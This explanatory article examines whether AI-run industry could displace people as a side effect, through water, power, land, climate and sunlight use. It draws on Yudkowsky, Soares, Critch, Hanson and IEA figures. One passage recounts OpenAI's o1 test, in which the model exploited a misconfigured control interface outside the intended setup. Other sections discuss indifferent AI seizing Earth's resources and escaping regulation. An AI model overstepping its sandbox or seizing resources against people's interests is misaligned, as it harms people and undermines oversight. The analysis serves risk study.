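# Human displacement as a side effect of AI industrial expansion and resource use

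## What side-effect displacement means and the quantities involved

Side-effect displacement means that people lose the land, energy, water, air, climate or sunlight they need because industry uses or alters it, with no aim of harming them. In one scenario from debates about artificial intelligence (AI), many AI systems, or companies that they run, do most of the world's production. They are at peace with one another and not hostile to people. They build power plants, mines, chip factories and robots, and the robots build more of the same. Each project has a sound business reason, but the total keeps growing until rivers run low, industrial facilities replace farmland and the climate moves outside the range that crops and people can tolerate. Researchers disagree about whether this could happen, how far it could go and what might stop it.

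The nearest comparison is wildlife, whose populations can shrink badly even when no one means them harm. Most land species in decline are declining because people have put their habitat to another use. A farmer who plows a prairie to grow wheat has nothing against the birds that nest there, but they still lose their nesting sites. The comparison is imperfect because people, unlike wildlife, can own land, go to court and vote, and because people have sometimes given up the use of land to protect wildlife.

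Side-effect displacement covers only unintended harm. It would include a city losing electricity because data centers had outbid it for power, but not an AI cutting the city's power to break resistance, even if just as many people froze in both cases. The harm can range from higher water bills to an uninhabitable planet.

### Terms

An externality is a cost of an activity that falls on others instead of on whoever carries it out. In Memphis, Tennessee, for example, the company xAI runs gas turbines to power a data center, a building full of servers that train and run AI models. Lea Reitmeier and Sylvan Lutz, in an explainer for the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, report that the site emits an estimated 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, enough to make it one of the largest emitters in the area. xAI gets the computing power, while people nearby are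 exposed to the exhaust even if the company means them no harm.

An indifferent AI gives human survival no weight. It would not use resources to hurt people, as a hostile AI would, but it also would not move a mine by one kilometer to save a village unless the move served some other goal.

A multipolar world is one in which many AI systems or AI-run organizations hold power and none rules the rest. Multipolarity and indifference to people are independent. A single ruling AI could be indifferent, and a multipolar world could contain AI systems that all care about people to some extent but jointly produce a result none of them would choose, as drivers do when their cars fill a city with smog. The two can also coincide. In the discussion under *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), a reader quotes a line about "a bunch of superintelligences"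 that do not care about people.

Doubling time is the time a growing quantity, such as the number of robots or energy use, takes to double. A quantity that grows at a steady yearly rate r doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years. *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics and projections, reports that data centers' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, while total electricity use grew by 3%. At 17% a year, data centers' electricity use would double in about 4.4 years. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by roughly a thousand and twenty by roughly a million, so a quantity that looks negligible today can matter a great deal later, but only if its growth continues.

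### Local, planetary and solar harm

Local harm reaches a town or region through its water, air, land and power supply. Cooling systems and chip factories both draw water. During a drought in 2021, Taiwan's government rationed water and gave the semiconductor industry priority over farming, as Reitmeier and Lutz recount. This was a small, clear case of displacement as a side effect, because farmers lost water without anyone intending to harm them. Mining for the metals in servers and batteries depletes groundwater, contaminates soil and strips forest, usually far from the people who use the AI. Even undersea data centers, which engineers have tried as a way to save on cooling, warm the water around them. Warmer water holds less oxygen and mixes less readily with the nutrient-rich layers below.

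Electricity is the channel that most people notice. Developers have proposed 140 data centers in the United Kingdom that could together need 50 gigawatts (GW), 5 GW more than the country's present peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. They will probably not build them all. The IEA argues in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that a large, steady customer can lower prices by spreading fixed costs in a region with spare power plants, but that new demand can raise prices where supply is tight because it forces new investment.

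Planetary harm works through systems that everyone shares. Greenhouse gases warm the whole planet no matter where they are emitted. Mines, solar farms and factories could take enough land from crops and forests to affect the world's food supply. Industry can also disturb the nitrogen and phosphorus flows that soils and seas depend on. If energy use grew large enough, its waste heat would matter too. Nearly all energy used in servers, motors and furnaces eventually becomes heat, whatever its source, so carbon-free power removes greenhouse gas emissions but not this heat.

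At the solar scale, the resource at stake is sunlight. Some writers expect a sufficiently advanced industry to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun that catch much of its light. Collectors between the Sun and Earth would darken the sky. They would also give off the energy they had used as infrared radiation, which can warm a planet but cannot support plant growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* discusses whether the builders of such a swarm would leave a gap for Earth.

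Harm at one scale is poor evidence of harm at a larger one. A town can run short of water while the world has plenty. Zoning or a better permit may fix that shortage, but a town cannot fix climate change with such measures. Loss of sunlight would require an industry that does not exist, billions of times larger than any on Earth.

### Energy flows for comparison

Energy is a convenient measure for comparing a data center, the living world and a star. A watt is one joule per second, so any yearly energy total converts to an average number of watts.

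| Energy flow | Average power (watts) | Multiple of human energy use | Doublings needed from data centers' use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers, 2025 | 5.5×10¹⁰ | 0.003 | 0 |
| Data centers, 2030 (projection) | 1.1×10¹¹ | 0.006 | 1 |
| All human energy use | 2×10¹³ | 1 | 8.5 |
| Photosynthesis | 10¹⁴ | 5 | 11 |
| Sunlight that Earth absorbs | 1.2×10¹⁷ | 6,000 | 21 |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8×10²⁶ | 19 trillion | 53 |

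All the figures are round. The one for human energy use includes energy that is later lost in power plants and refineries. As a rough check, the IEA equates 13 exajoules (13×10¹⁸ joules) with 3% of the energy that reaches final users worldwide, which puts final use at about 430 exajoules a year, or 1.4×10¹³ W. Most of the gap between the two figures is energy lost on the way to users. Carl Shulman, who studies the economics of advanced AI, gives the same order of magnitude for human energy use in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) The figure for human energy use comes to about 2,400 W per person, while a human body runs on about 100 W, of which the brain uses about 20.

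Plants, algae and some bacteria store sunlight as chemical energy through photosynthesis, and nearly all food depends on this process. Industry already uses energy at about a fifth of the rate at which photosynthesis captures it worldwide. Industrial energy use would reach that rate after slightly more than two doublings.

About 1.7×10¹⁷ W of sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere, which Shulman rounds to 2×10¹⁷. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30% of it, and the remaining 1.2×10¹⁷ W warms the surface and drives winds, rain and ocean currents. Shulman considers an economy of AI systems and robots that harvests 5% or 10% of the incoming light. It would use 500 to 1,000 times as much energy as people use today, or more than a million watts for every person alive. Its waste heat would then become a serious constraint on Earth, which is one reason to expect pressure to move industry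 into space.

Far more solar energy is available beyond Earth. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is the area of Earth's disk divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit. This equals (R/2d)², where R is Earth's radius (6,371 km) and d is its distance from the Sun (150 million km). The result is about 4.5×10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion, which is also the fraction Yudkowsky uses. People with opposite expectations start from this number. An industry in space would give up very little by leaving Earth its light, but Earth's share would also be a very small part of the energy available to those who ran that industry.

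### Where AI stands today

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. That is an average of 55 GW, or roughly 0.3% of human energy use. AI's share was smaller, because much of the electricity served ordinary computing such as web hosting and storage. Counting the fuel burned to generate the electricity would raise the percentage, perhaps to double, because a gas or coal plant burns two or three units of fuel energy for each unit of electricity it delivers. Data centers took about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, based on the total of 28,200 TWh given in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

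Projections of data-center electricity use in 2030 are about twice the present level. The IEA earlier estimated 950 TWh, about 3% of the world's electricity by then, with consumption in AI-focused centers tripling. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects about 1,000 TWh (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The higher figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario (Davies, 2026, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*), which includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but does not assume that governments will keep every pledge (Evans, 2026, *IEA*, Carbon Brief's guide to the Outlook). The projection therefore depends on these policy assumptions and is not an upper bound. The IEA's analysts think that shortages of grid connections, turbines and memory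 chips have made much faster growth before 2030 less likely, but that demand after 2030 could be higher than expected.

If data centers doubled their energy use to 1,000 TWh, they would still account for only around 0.6% of today's human energy use. Their global shares of water and land are also small. Reitmeier and Lutz cite a projection that AI could account for 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters of water withdrawals in 2027, or 0.1% to 0.2% of what people withdraw worldwide. Researchers at the United Nations University project a land footprint of more than 14,500 square kilometers by 2030, including power generation and supply chains, according to UN India's summary, *AI’s environmental costs threaten water, land and climate*. That is twice the size of greater Jakarta and about 0.01% of Earth's land.

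The climate figures are less settled. In November the IEA projected that data centers' carbon dioxide emissions would rise by 70% by 2030, with natural gas supplying around 60% of their electricity in the United States and coal nearly half in China. Its earlier work put these emissions at about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2% of the power sector's total. Reitmeier and Lutz estimate an increase of 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes by 2035, so even the smallest increase they estimate exceeds the IEA's total for data centers. At the top of that range, data centers would still produce only a few percent of the world's emissions. Evans reports that the Outlook projects at least 2.4°C of warming this century, but the overwhelming majority of that comes from other uses of fossil fuel.

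The burden is concentrated in a few places, so global averages understate it there. The United States accounted for 45% of data centers' electricity use in 2024, China 25% and Europe 15%. Within those regions, the load is concentrated at a few sites. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, close to the average draw of all the world's data centers in 2025. By 2027, one rack of AI servers, no bigger than a large refrigerator, could have the peak demand of 65 households. A town that hosts thousands of these racks can have trouble with its power, water or air even while the global share stays under 1%.

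AI's physical growth currently causes local harm. Planetary harm would require growth that has not happened, and solar harm would require far more. AI could also raise energy use indirectly by making the rest of the economy larger. The IEA's modelers estimate this effect at 1% to 4% of world energy demand in 2035, which could be several times what data centers use now, but this too would be a modest addition to existing pressures. If data centers' energy use kept growing at its 2025 rate, it would take about 37 years to match humanity's present energy use. The larger dangers become plausible soon only if there is an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth of physical production once robots and factories can build more robots and factories without human labor. Estimates of how fast that growth could be differ widely.

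### Four views of the outcome

Proponents of the indifference view, such as Yudkowsky, expect AI systems that give human survival no weight to use up Earth's land, energy and sunlight like any other material, because nothing in their goals would stop them. On the competition view, people could lose their habitat even if no AI wanted that, because any company or AI system that held back for their sake would lose ground to rivals that did not. Others reply that people need such a small share of what a solar-scale economy could use that slight concern for them, or a slight advantage in dealing with them, would be reason enough to leave them that share. On the institutional view, the outcome depends on who owns the land, the machines and the sunlight, and on whether courts, regulators and treaties can still enforce limits.

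## The view that indifferent AI would destroy the human habitat

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that AI could make Earth uninhabitable without any ill will. Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. Such an AI could pursue almost any goal better with more energy to run machines and more matter to build them. Earth contains a large amount of matter, and its living things hold energy, though sunlight provides more. An indifferent AI would therefore gain by using the ground, air and light that people need to live, and would lose nothing it valued.

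In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI could harvest Earth as well as the asteroids and the Sun, even though they offer far more, so Earth's living matter only has to yield more energy than it takes to collect. Soares recalls, from memory, that burning a square meter of the living world releases about ten times the energy that a day's sunlight brings to the same area. Even if that held for the whole planet, the one-time gain would equal about ten days of Earth's sunlight, which is as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 0.0004 seconds. Soares argues that the AI would still take it because extra energy would speed up its work, and an earlier start would let its probes reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

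If the AI enclosed the Sun in collectors (a Dyson swarm), Earth would freeze, and people could die even if the AI had left the land intact. Damage could also come much earlier, because the AI's industry would begin on Earth. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that wants only a few solar systems' worth of resources. Its most direct route to them would be to extract what it needed from Earth first, which would leave the planet uninhabitable even if the AI never built a Dyson swarm.

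### The $77 comparison

Some advocates of rapid AI development, who call themselves effective accelerationists, say that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* sets out to refute only that claim. It compares Earth's share of the Sun's light, 4.5×10⁻¹⁰, to the same share of LVMH head Bernard Arnault's fortune, which was about $170 billion. That share is about $77. Arnault could give a stranger $77 without noticing, but a stranger who asks for it should not expect to get it, because being able to afford a gift is not a reason to make it. Likewise, the builders of a Dyson swarm, a group of solar collectors around the Sun, would still do slightly better if they left no gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

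In Yudkowsky's view, people's survival would depend on whether the AI cared about them, and the size of the solar system would hardly matter. At 100 watts each, the bodies of eight billion people run on 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food takes much more light, because plants store only a small part of what they receive, but it still does not take the whole output of a star.

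Readers of the essay on the forum LessWrong objected that Arnault does give to charity. One of them put the total at around $100 million, more than a million times $77, so it would have been right to expect him to spare a little for other people. But Arnault picks the causes. Yudkowsky points out that even if he gave away $77 at a time at random, his fortune would run out before the three-billionth gift, and there are far more than three billion possible recipients and purposes. Another reader noted that people would be asking to keep something they already have, which is a more modest request than asking for money. Most humans would give weight to that difference, but an AI would do so only if it had some scruple about taking what others have.

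### Why trade would not protect people

A more hopeful argument relies on comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo set out in the early nineteenth century. The principle is that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two invented countries, each of which wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Country | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
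|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at making both hot dogs and buns, but it gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. If Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and trades 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns, both countries get everything they wanted with less work.

Suppose that Freedonia could seize Sylvania's farmland and use it to make its own hot dogs and buns in 20 hours. Conquest would save Freedonia six hours, compared with one hour from trade. If the conquest takes less than five hours of work, Freedonia does better by taking the land, and the Sylvanians lose their source of food. Ricardo's principle is still true, but it compares trading with leaving the other side alone and doesn't cover taking its land by force.

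*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky on LessWrong, points out that the argument from comparative advantage assumes both traders own themselves and are free to walk away. Trade has not always secured that freedom. European colonists took Native Americans' land even though they also traded with them, and *Comparative advantage and AI* calls it a serious mistake to think that this trade was small. An older post, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, describes an AI so much more productive than its human partner that trying to seize the partner's resources would be worthwhile even with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. The same AI would trade if people already had guarantees against seizure, so trade depends on that protection and cannot supply it.

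Even if AIs seized nothing, people could earn too little from trade to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that comparative advantage does not keep wages above any particular level. If an AI could do a person's work on 5 watts, no buyer would pay the person more than the AI's work costs, which might be little more than the price of those 5 watts. The person's body needs 100 watts, so someone with no other income would starve even if every exchange was voluntary.

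Others hope that AI would keep people around because they are useful or interesting, for instance because they make art or discover truths. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a sufficiently capable AI could almost always rearrange the same matter into something that served its purpose better. Even if an AI did keep people because they were useful, it might treat them badly. Farmers keep hens because nobody has found a more efficient way to make eggs, and they crowd them into miserable conditions because that is efficient too.

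### What happened to horses

Horses are the standard example of a population whose upkeep came to cost more than its work was worth. According to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920, 14.5 million in 1940 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, a fall of 87% in 38 years. The tractor was their main replacement on farms, though Soares mentions the automobile. A 1943 study in the South found that for some operations a tractor cut operating costs per acre by as much as half compared with mules.

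Yudkowsky writes of horses going to glue factories, though pet food was the larger business by mid-century. Csorba's yearly figures show that federally inspected plants slaughtered a total of about 2.7 million horses and mules for animal food from 1948 through 1958, equal to about 40% of the drop in numbers on farms. In 1940, such slaughter equaled only 6% of the drop. Much of the earlier decline probably happened because farmers bred fewer replacements, so a population can collapse without much killing.

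The land that fed the horses is a closer parallel to human habitat. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that horses and mules consumed the output of about 27% of US harvested cropland between 1880 and 1920. The area peaked in 1915 at about 93 million acres, nearly the size of Montana. Once engines did the animals' work, growing oats for them was a poor use of land, and farmers could use the fields for something else.

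Horses did not disappear, however. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* counts 6.65 million in the United States in 2023, on and off farms. Soares accepts that horses outlived their economic use because some people enjoy having them, and says that an AI that liked people in a similar way would not kill them. The example supports the claim that economic value is unreliable protection, but it also shows that a fondness many people do not share can preserve millions of animals. Horses, like wildlife, also never had the legal rights that might protect people.

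### Would any AI want that much?

The sunlight argument assumes that at least one AI will have goals that require vast resources, and the means to get them. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that an AI's goals might be easy to satisfy or might concern only the near future. If all superintelligences had such limited goals, each might use a few gigawatts and seek no more. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes that developers consider giving AI systems things they turn out to want that are easy to provide, so that the systems have less reason to work against the developers.

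Yudkowsky replies that developers would replace such systems. If OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or a startup would continue. A thousand such systems would not prevent someone from building an ambitious one, just as people who retire after their first million do not prevent others from becoming billionaires. A reader of Soares's post observes that no single system would have to rule alone, because several could divide the resources among themselves and leave people out of the agreement.

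Yudkowsky cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model as evidence that training already favors persistence. The task was to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but a fault in the test setup kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. OpenAI had rewarded the model in training for chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, and Yudkowsky argues that this teaches a model to look for another way when the first one fails.

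The example shows that the model persisted in finding a way to complete its task, not that it would pursue a goal without limit. The task ended when it printed the text. Customers will pay for a system that works hard on a job, but many also want it to stay within a budget and stop when the job is done. AI Impacts similarly argues that the kind of goal-directedness that markets and training favor may not be the kind that leads to a drive to control everything.

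Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many goals would be insatiable if even one of them were open-ended. A person, similarly, wants only so much oxygen but may never run out of ways to improve the world. Even a goal as small as painting one car red could absorb more resources, they argue, because the AI could keep checking the color and adding protection against anyone who might paint it blue. They also doubt that a lazy AI would stay lazy. *Can we just make it lazy?* notes that a lazy but very capable AI might find that the easiest way to finish a job was to build a harder-working AI. Developers could train against this, but *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* predicts that such training would have only a superficial effect, which would fail as the AI grew more capable and modified itself.

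These answers make unlimited demand for resources plausible, but they do not show that it is the normal result of training. The prediction about surface patches concerns systems far more capable than o1, and it rests mainly on the view that a goal without limits on effort, time and space is simpler than one with them. The replacement argument is stronger because it requires only that one developer build one expansive system. That system would still have to get the resources before other systems or governments could stop it.

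### How likely is complete indifference?

The argument is valid for a completely indifferent AI that nobody can stop or punish. Such an AI places no value on human survival, so it would take people's habitat even if leaving it alone meant giving up less than a billionth of its resources. An AI that cared even slightly would spare people if it valued their survival more than what it had to give up, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that this amount is tiny.

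In the post, Soares defends only the case where v is zero. In the comments, Soares calls it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. Soares does not find this reassuring, because the AI might satisfy that concern with an improved imitation of humanity, which Soares counts as death for the people who exist now.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI fond of humanity might still want to change it, just as people who love nature might remove malaria mosquitoes and flesh-eating larvae if they could. The AI might store people's minds as software to save matter, or value all animals almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. They offer these scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. They are pessimistic because developers cannot yet choose an AI's goals precisely,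 and only a small range of possible goals would lead an AI to care about people in a way they would welcome.

That is a good reason to doubt that an AI's slight concern for people would give them a good future. It is a weaker reason to expect them to lose their habitat, since one of the flawed outcomes on the same list is a small habitable world where the AI grants people's wishes, including cruel ones. An AI that edited people because it was fond of them would be changing them on purpose, which is a different danger from displacing them as a side effect.

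People might not need an AI's affection to survive. Another reader of Soares's post suggests that AI systems trained on human culture could pick up a general respect for the boundaries of other beings, one that would apply equally to a civilization of octopuses. Such a system would leave people alone because they were already there. It is an open question whether training produces this kind of restraint, and whether it would last as the system grew more capable. Considerate behavior in today's models is only weak evidence, because none of them has ever been able to take the sunlight people depend on.

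## The view that competition would displace people even if no AI wanted it

On the competition view, AI would displace people even if it cared about them. A company or AI system that gives up land, energy or time for people's sake grows more slowly than rivals that give up nothing, and if the difference lasts long enough, the rivals end up with nearly all the resources. Fishing fleets face the same problem on a small scale. Even if every captain wants the fish to last, one who keeps catching too little cannot pay for the boat.

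### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his scenario, software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them. Companies that keep human managers react more slowly and lose business, so nearly every industry adopts the software. The most automated companies, in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another. Some run robotic factories that can build almost anything if they have materials, electricity and a site. Eventually this "production web" needs nothing from companies outside it.

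People do well at first. Goods are cheap, and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. Regulation falls behind, partly because courts that judge companies by their benefit to consumers find no harm to punish. The companies also switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, and auditors lose the paper trail. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or ruin resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

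Critch then retells the story with the roles changed but the same ending each time. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate and keep pace with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries attract business with looser rules and the rest must follow or fall behind. In the fastest version, factories that build factories begin to cover the Earth in the second year. Each one builds five more a day, so their number doubles about every nine hours.

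Critch compares such a process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. The person in front changes from one block to the next, and anyone who wanders off soon catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than holding one person back. Similarly, if regulators fixed or closed one company in the production web, another could take over its work. Critch therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure, as well as building AI systems that strongly object to displacing people.

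The retellings change who does what and when, but in all of them regulators fall behind permanently and the companies' goals give no lasting weight to people. The stories illustrate how the outcome could be the same no matter who performs each step. They assume that rules fail without showing why they must. A reader of the post questioned another assumption, that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can rebel. The reader expected that more work on the scenarios could answer most of these doubts.

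### Earlier versions of the argument

Competition has displaced people before. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the spread of farming as an example. Farmers got more food from an area of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, so most people would probably not have chosen this result. Some of the displacement was by force, so it was not purely a side effect, but it did not require anyone to want foraging to end.

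In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) worked out how such selection would affect colonists spreading from star to star. Let G be the average number of new colonies that each frontier colony founds. If G is 2, colonists can leave a little earlier with fewer resources and still more than replace themselves. Those who leave earlier pull ahead, and their descendants become the new frontier. This continues until G falls to 1. The colonists who remain in front maximize x/T, where x is the distance between successive colonies and T is the time between generations, subject to G being at least 1. They put all the resources they can into speed, and on average only one of the ships that a colony launches survives to found another.

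The result holds only if colonists' values vary, colonies are free to act on them, and the expansion goes on long enough for selection to work. Nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed stars, so whoever arrives first keeps them. Even then, colonists in the model may not strip every place they pass, because those who fall behind the frontier mostly hurry to catch up. This can leave an untouched star system like ours among large unused resources. Hanson (2008) later wrote that our descendants' behavior at such a frontier would depend on how strongly they coordinate.

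*The Future of Human Evolution*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), considers how selection would act on future minds, including software minds that can copy themselves. Minds that spend time on friendship, art and play would lose ground to minds that only work. Bostrom says they might run out of resources and die out, or they might keep all they have while their share of a growing total shrinks. This distinction matters for side-effect displacement because people who keep their land, water and climate have not lost their habitat, however rich their neighbors become. But Bostrom doubts that a shrinking minority could keep stronger competitors from taking its property in the long run.

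Scott Alexander applied the argument to companies in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagined one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade with each other and expand without limit, even if no person wanted either product. Alexander noted that this might never happen, because the first companies exist to sell to people, later ones exist to supply those companies, and people ultimately own the shares, so a closed loop would have to form by accident. He worried more about externalities, since companies with human managers already damage the environment for profit, and automated ones would have only the ethical limits that someone had programmed into them. He did not expect this future, mainly because he thought superintelligence would probably arrive before companies could build a whole economy around AI.

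### Disempowerment and selection among AI systems

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That reason weakens once AI does the work, and people could lose control of the economy. They might still live well on investments or state benefits while their share of the economy shrinks. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as total output rises. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains for things that only people need.

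Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also expect competition to force companies to hand over decisions they would rather keep. They think a lasting balance among several AI systems would be bad for people's access to resources. But they doubt the balance would last, because small differences in intelligence could grow as the systems improved themselves. If one system came to dominate, competitive pressure would end and people's fate would depend on that system's goals. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share. A long period of slow progress would give regulators time they would not have in the production web scenario.

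Evidence for selection among AI systems is only beginning to appear. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up markets of 20 AI agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. In each round, the agents got the same arithmetic problem, earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The experimenters replaced bankrupt agents with new ones whose instructions were altered copies of those of the most profitable survivors.

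Over 25 rounds, average token use fell from 309 to 160 and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. No rule penalized accuracy, but working through a problem takes tokens, so selection against long answers also removed correct ones. The agents could not have planned this, because they never learned the payment rule and got no feedback. Competition could degrade a healthy river in the same way if protecting it costs money and nobody pays for the protection. In a second market, where tokens were free and a wrong answer cost 500 units, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In both markets, selection favored whatever was more profitable. The first market was also unusual, since few real customers would pay in full for wrong answers.

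Who selects AI systems therefore matters. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and prone to flattery rather than greedy for resources. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise predicts that people will decide, at least at first, which AI systems get computing power and so which ones have successors. People's influence would weaken if machines sold mostly to other machines. Selecting for usefulness also doesn't rule out harm to third parties, because an obedient AI can drain an aquifer at a customer's request.

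*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models selection on people and AI systems together. In the model, selection does not favor AI behavior that helps people merely because both sides would gain, but it can favor a mixture of helpful and self-directed behavior over either one alone. A population with mixed behavior can grow faster in the long run because conditions vary, and a population that always behaves the same way can suffer a loss that sets back all its later growth.

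### The argument in numbers

A simple model shows how much a competitor could lose by protecting people. Two actors start at the same size and would double at the same rate if both reinvested everything they produced, but one diverts 1% of its reinvestment to protecting people. By the time the rival has doubled n times, the protective actor has doubled only 0.99n times, so its relative size is 2^(−0.01n). Humanity's present energy use would have to double about 44 times to equal the Sun's total output. After the rival has doubled 44 times, the protective actor is about 74% as large (2^(−0.44)).

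An actor that pauses its growth for a time p, when the doubling time is T, ends up 2^(−p/T) times as large as a rival that kept growing. Unlike the loss in relative size from a continuing 1% diversion, which depends on the number of doublings, the loss from a pause of a given length depends on the doubling time.

| What the protective actor does | Its size compared with its rival's after the rival's 44th doubling |
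|---|---|
| Diverts 1% of reinvestment throughout | 74% |
| Diverts 10% of reinvestment throughout | 5% |
| Pays a fixed amount per year, equal to 1% of reinvestment at the start | 99% |
| Pauses for a month, with a doubling time of a year | 94% |
| Pauses for a month, with a doubling time of a month | 50% |
| Pauses for a month, with a doubling time of a week | 5% |

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow development by about a month. He points out that if competing actors all accepted this delay, none would lose ground to the others. They would reach the Sun's full output a month later, and the Sun has about five billion years left, so society as a whole would lose almost nothing. But an actor that went even a few days faster than its competitors could take a much larger share. Although Christiano was thinking mainly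 of AI systems in conflict, the same reasoning also applies to a peaceful race for unclaimed resources.

The competition view depends heavily on how fast industry could double in size. If it doubled every year, an actor could pause for a month for people's sake without falling far behind its competitors. If it doubled every week, the same pause would leave the actor 95% smaller relative to competitors that kept growing, so it might not dare to pause.

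### Can protective actors keep up?

One reply is that protecting people would take too few resources to decide the race. The fixed-cost row of the table supports this. People need a certain amount of land, water and sunlight, and that amount does not double each time industry does. If the amount set aside for them stays fixed, the protective actor falls 1% behind and then keeps pace. Even if it kept diverting 1%, it would take 664 doublings to fall to a hundredth of its rival's size, far more than the solar system has room for. *Space races* raises a similar doubt about Hanson's model, because colonists who make very long jumps between settlements go through few generations, which gives selection less time to act. This reply assumes that protection takes few resources and that the amount stops growing. It fails if protecting people means leaving Earth's best sites and materials alone during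 the weeks when everyone else is doubling.

A protective actor might also expand as fast as possible, exactly as its rival does, and spend its wealth on people once the race was over. This would work only if the actor kept its original goals as it grew and the race eventually ended. Software can keep its goals more easily than living things can, because error-correcting codes can prevent a stored goal from changing when it is copied, though learning and redesign could still change it. But people now on Earth need breathable air and water every day, so the actor could postpone only some of its help, such as building new homes for people in space. Restoring a river after industry had doubled 40 times would do nothing for the people who depended on it in the meantime.

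Another reply is that the race ends when no unclaimed resources remain. Once every asteroid and every patch of sunlight has an owner, faster growth no longer brings more of them, and a slower actor can keep what it has. In the 1% case, the protective actor would hold about 42% of the two actors' combined resources at that point, far more than people need. This requires that owners can defend their claims or have someone enforce them. Assadi treats a strong advantage for defenders as one of three conditions that could let people escape competitive pressure. Bostrom is less confident about property rights, because a much stronger party can steal outright or get governments to write laws in its favor. Expecting the race to end this way would also intensify it, since each actor would want to own as much as possible by then.

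Neither reply deals fully with planetary harm. A protective actor that survived with 42% of the industry could protect the people on its land from eviction, but it might still be unable to protect them from the climate, because the other 58% would heat the same atmosphere.

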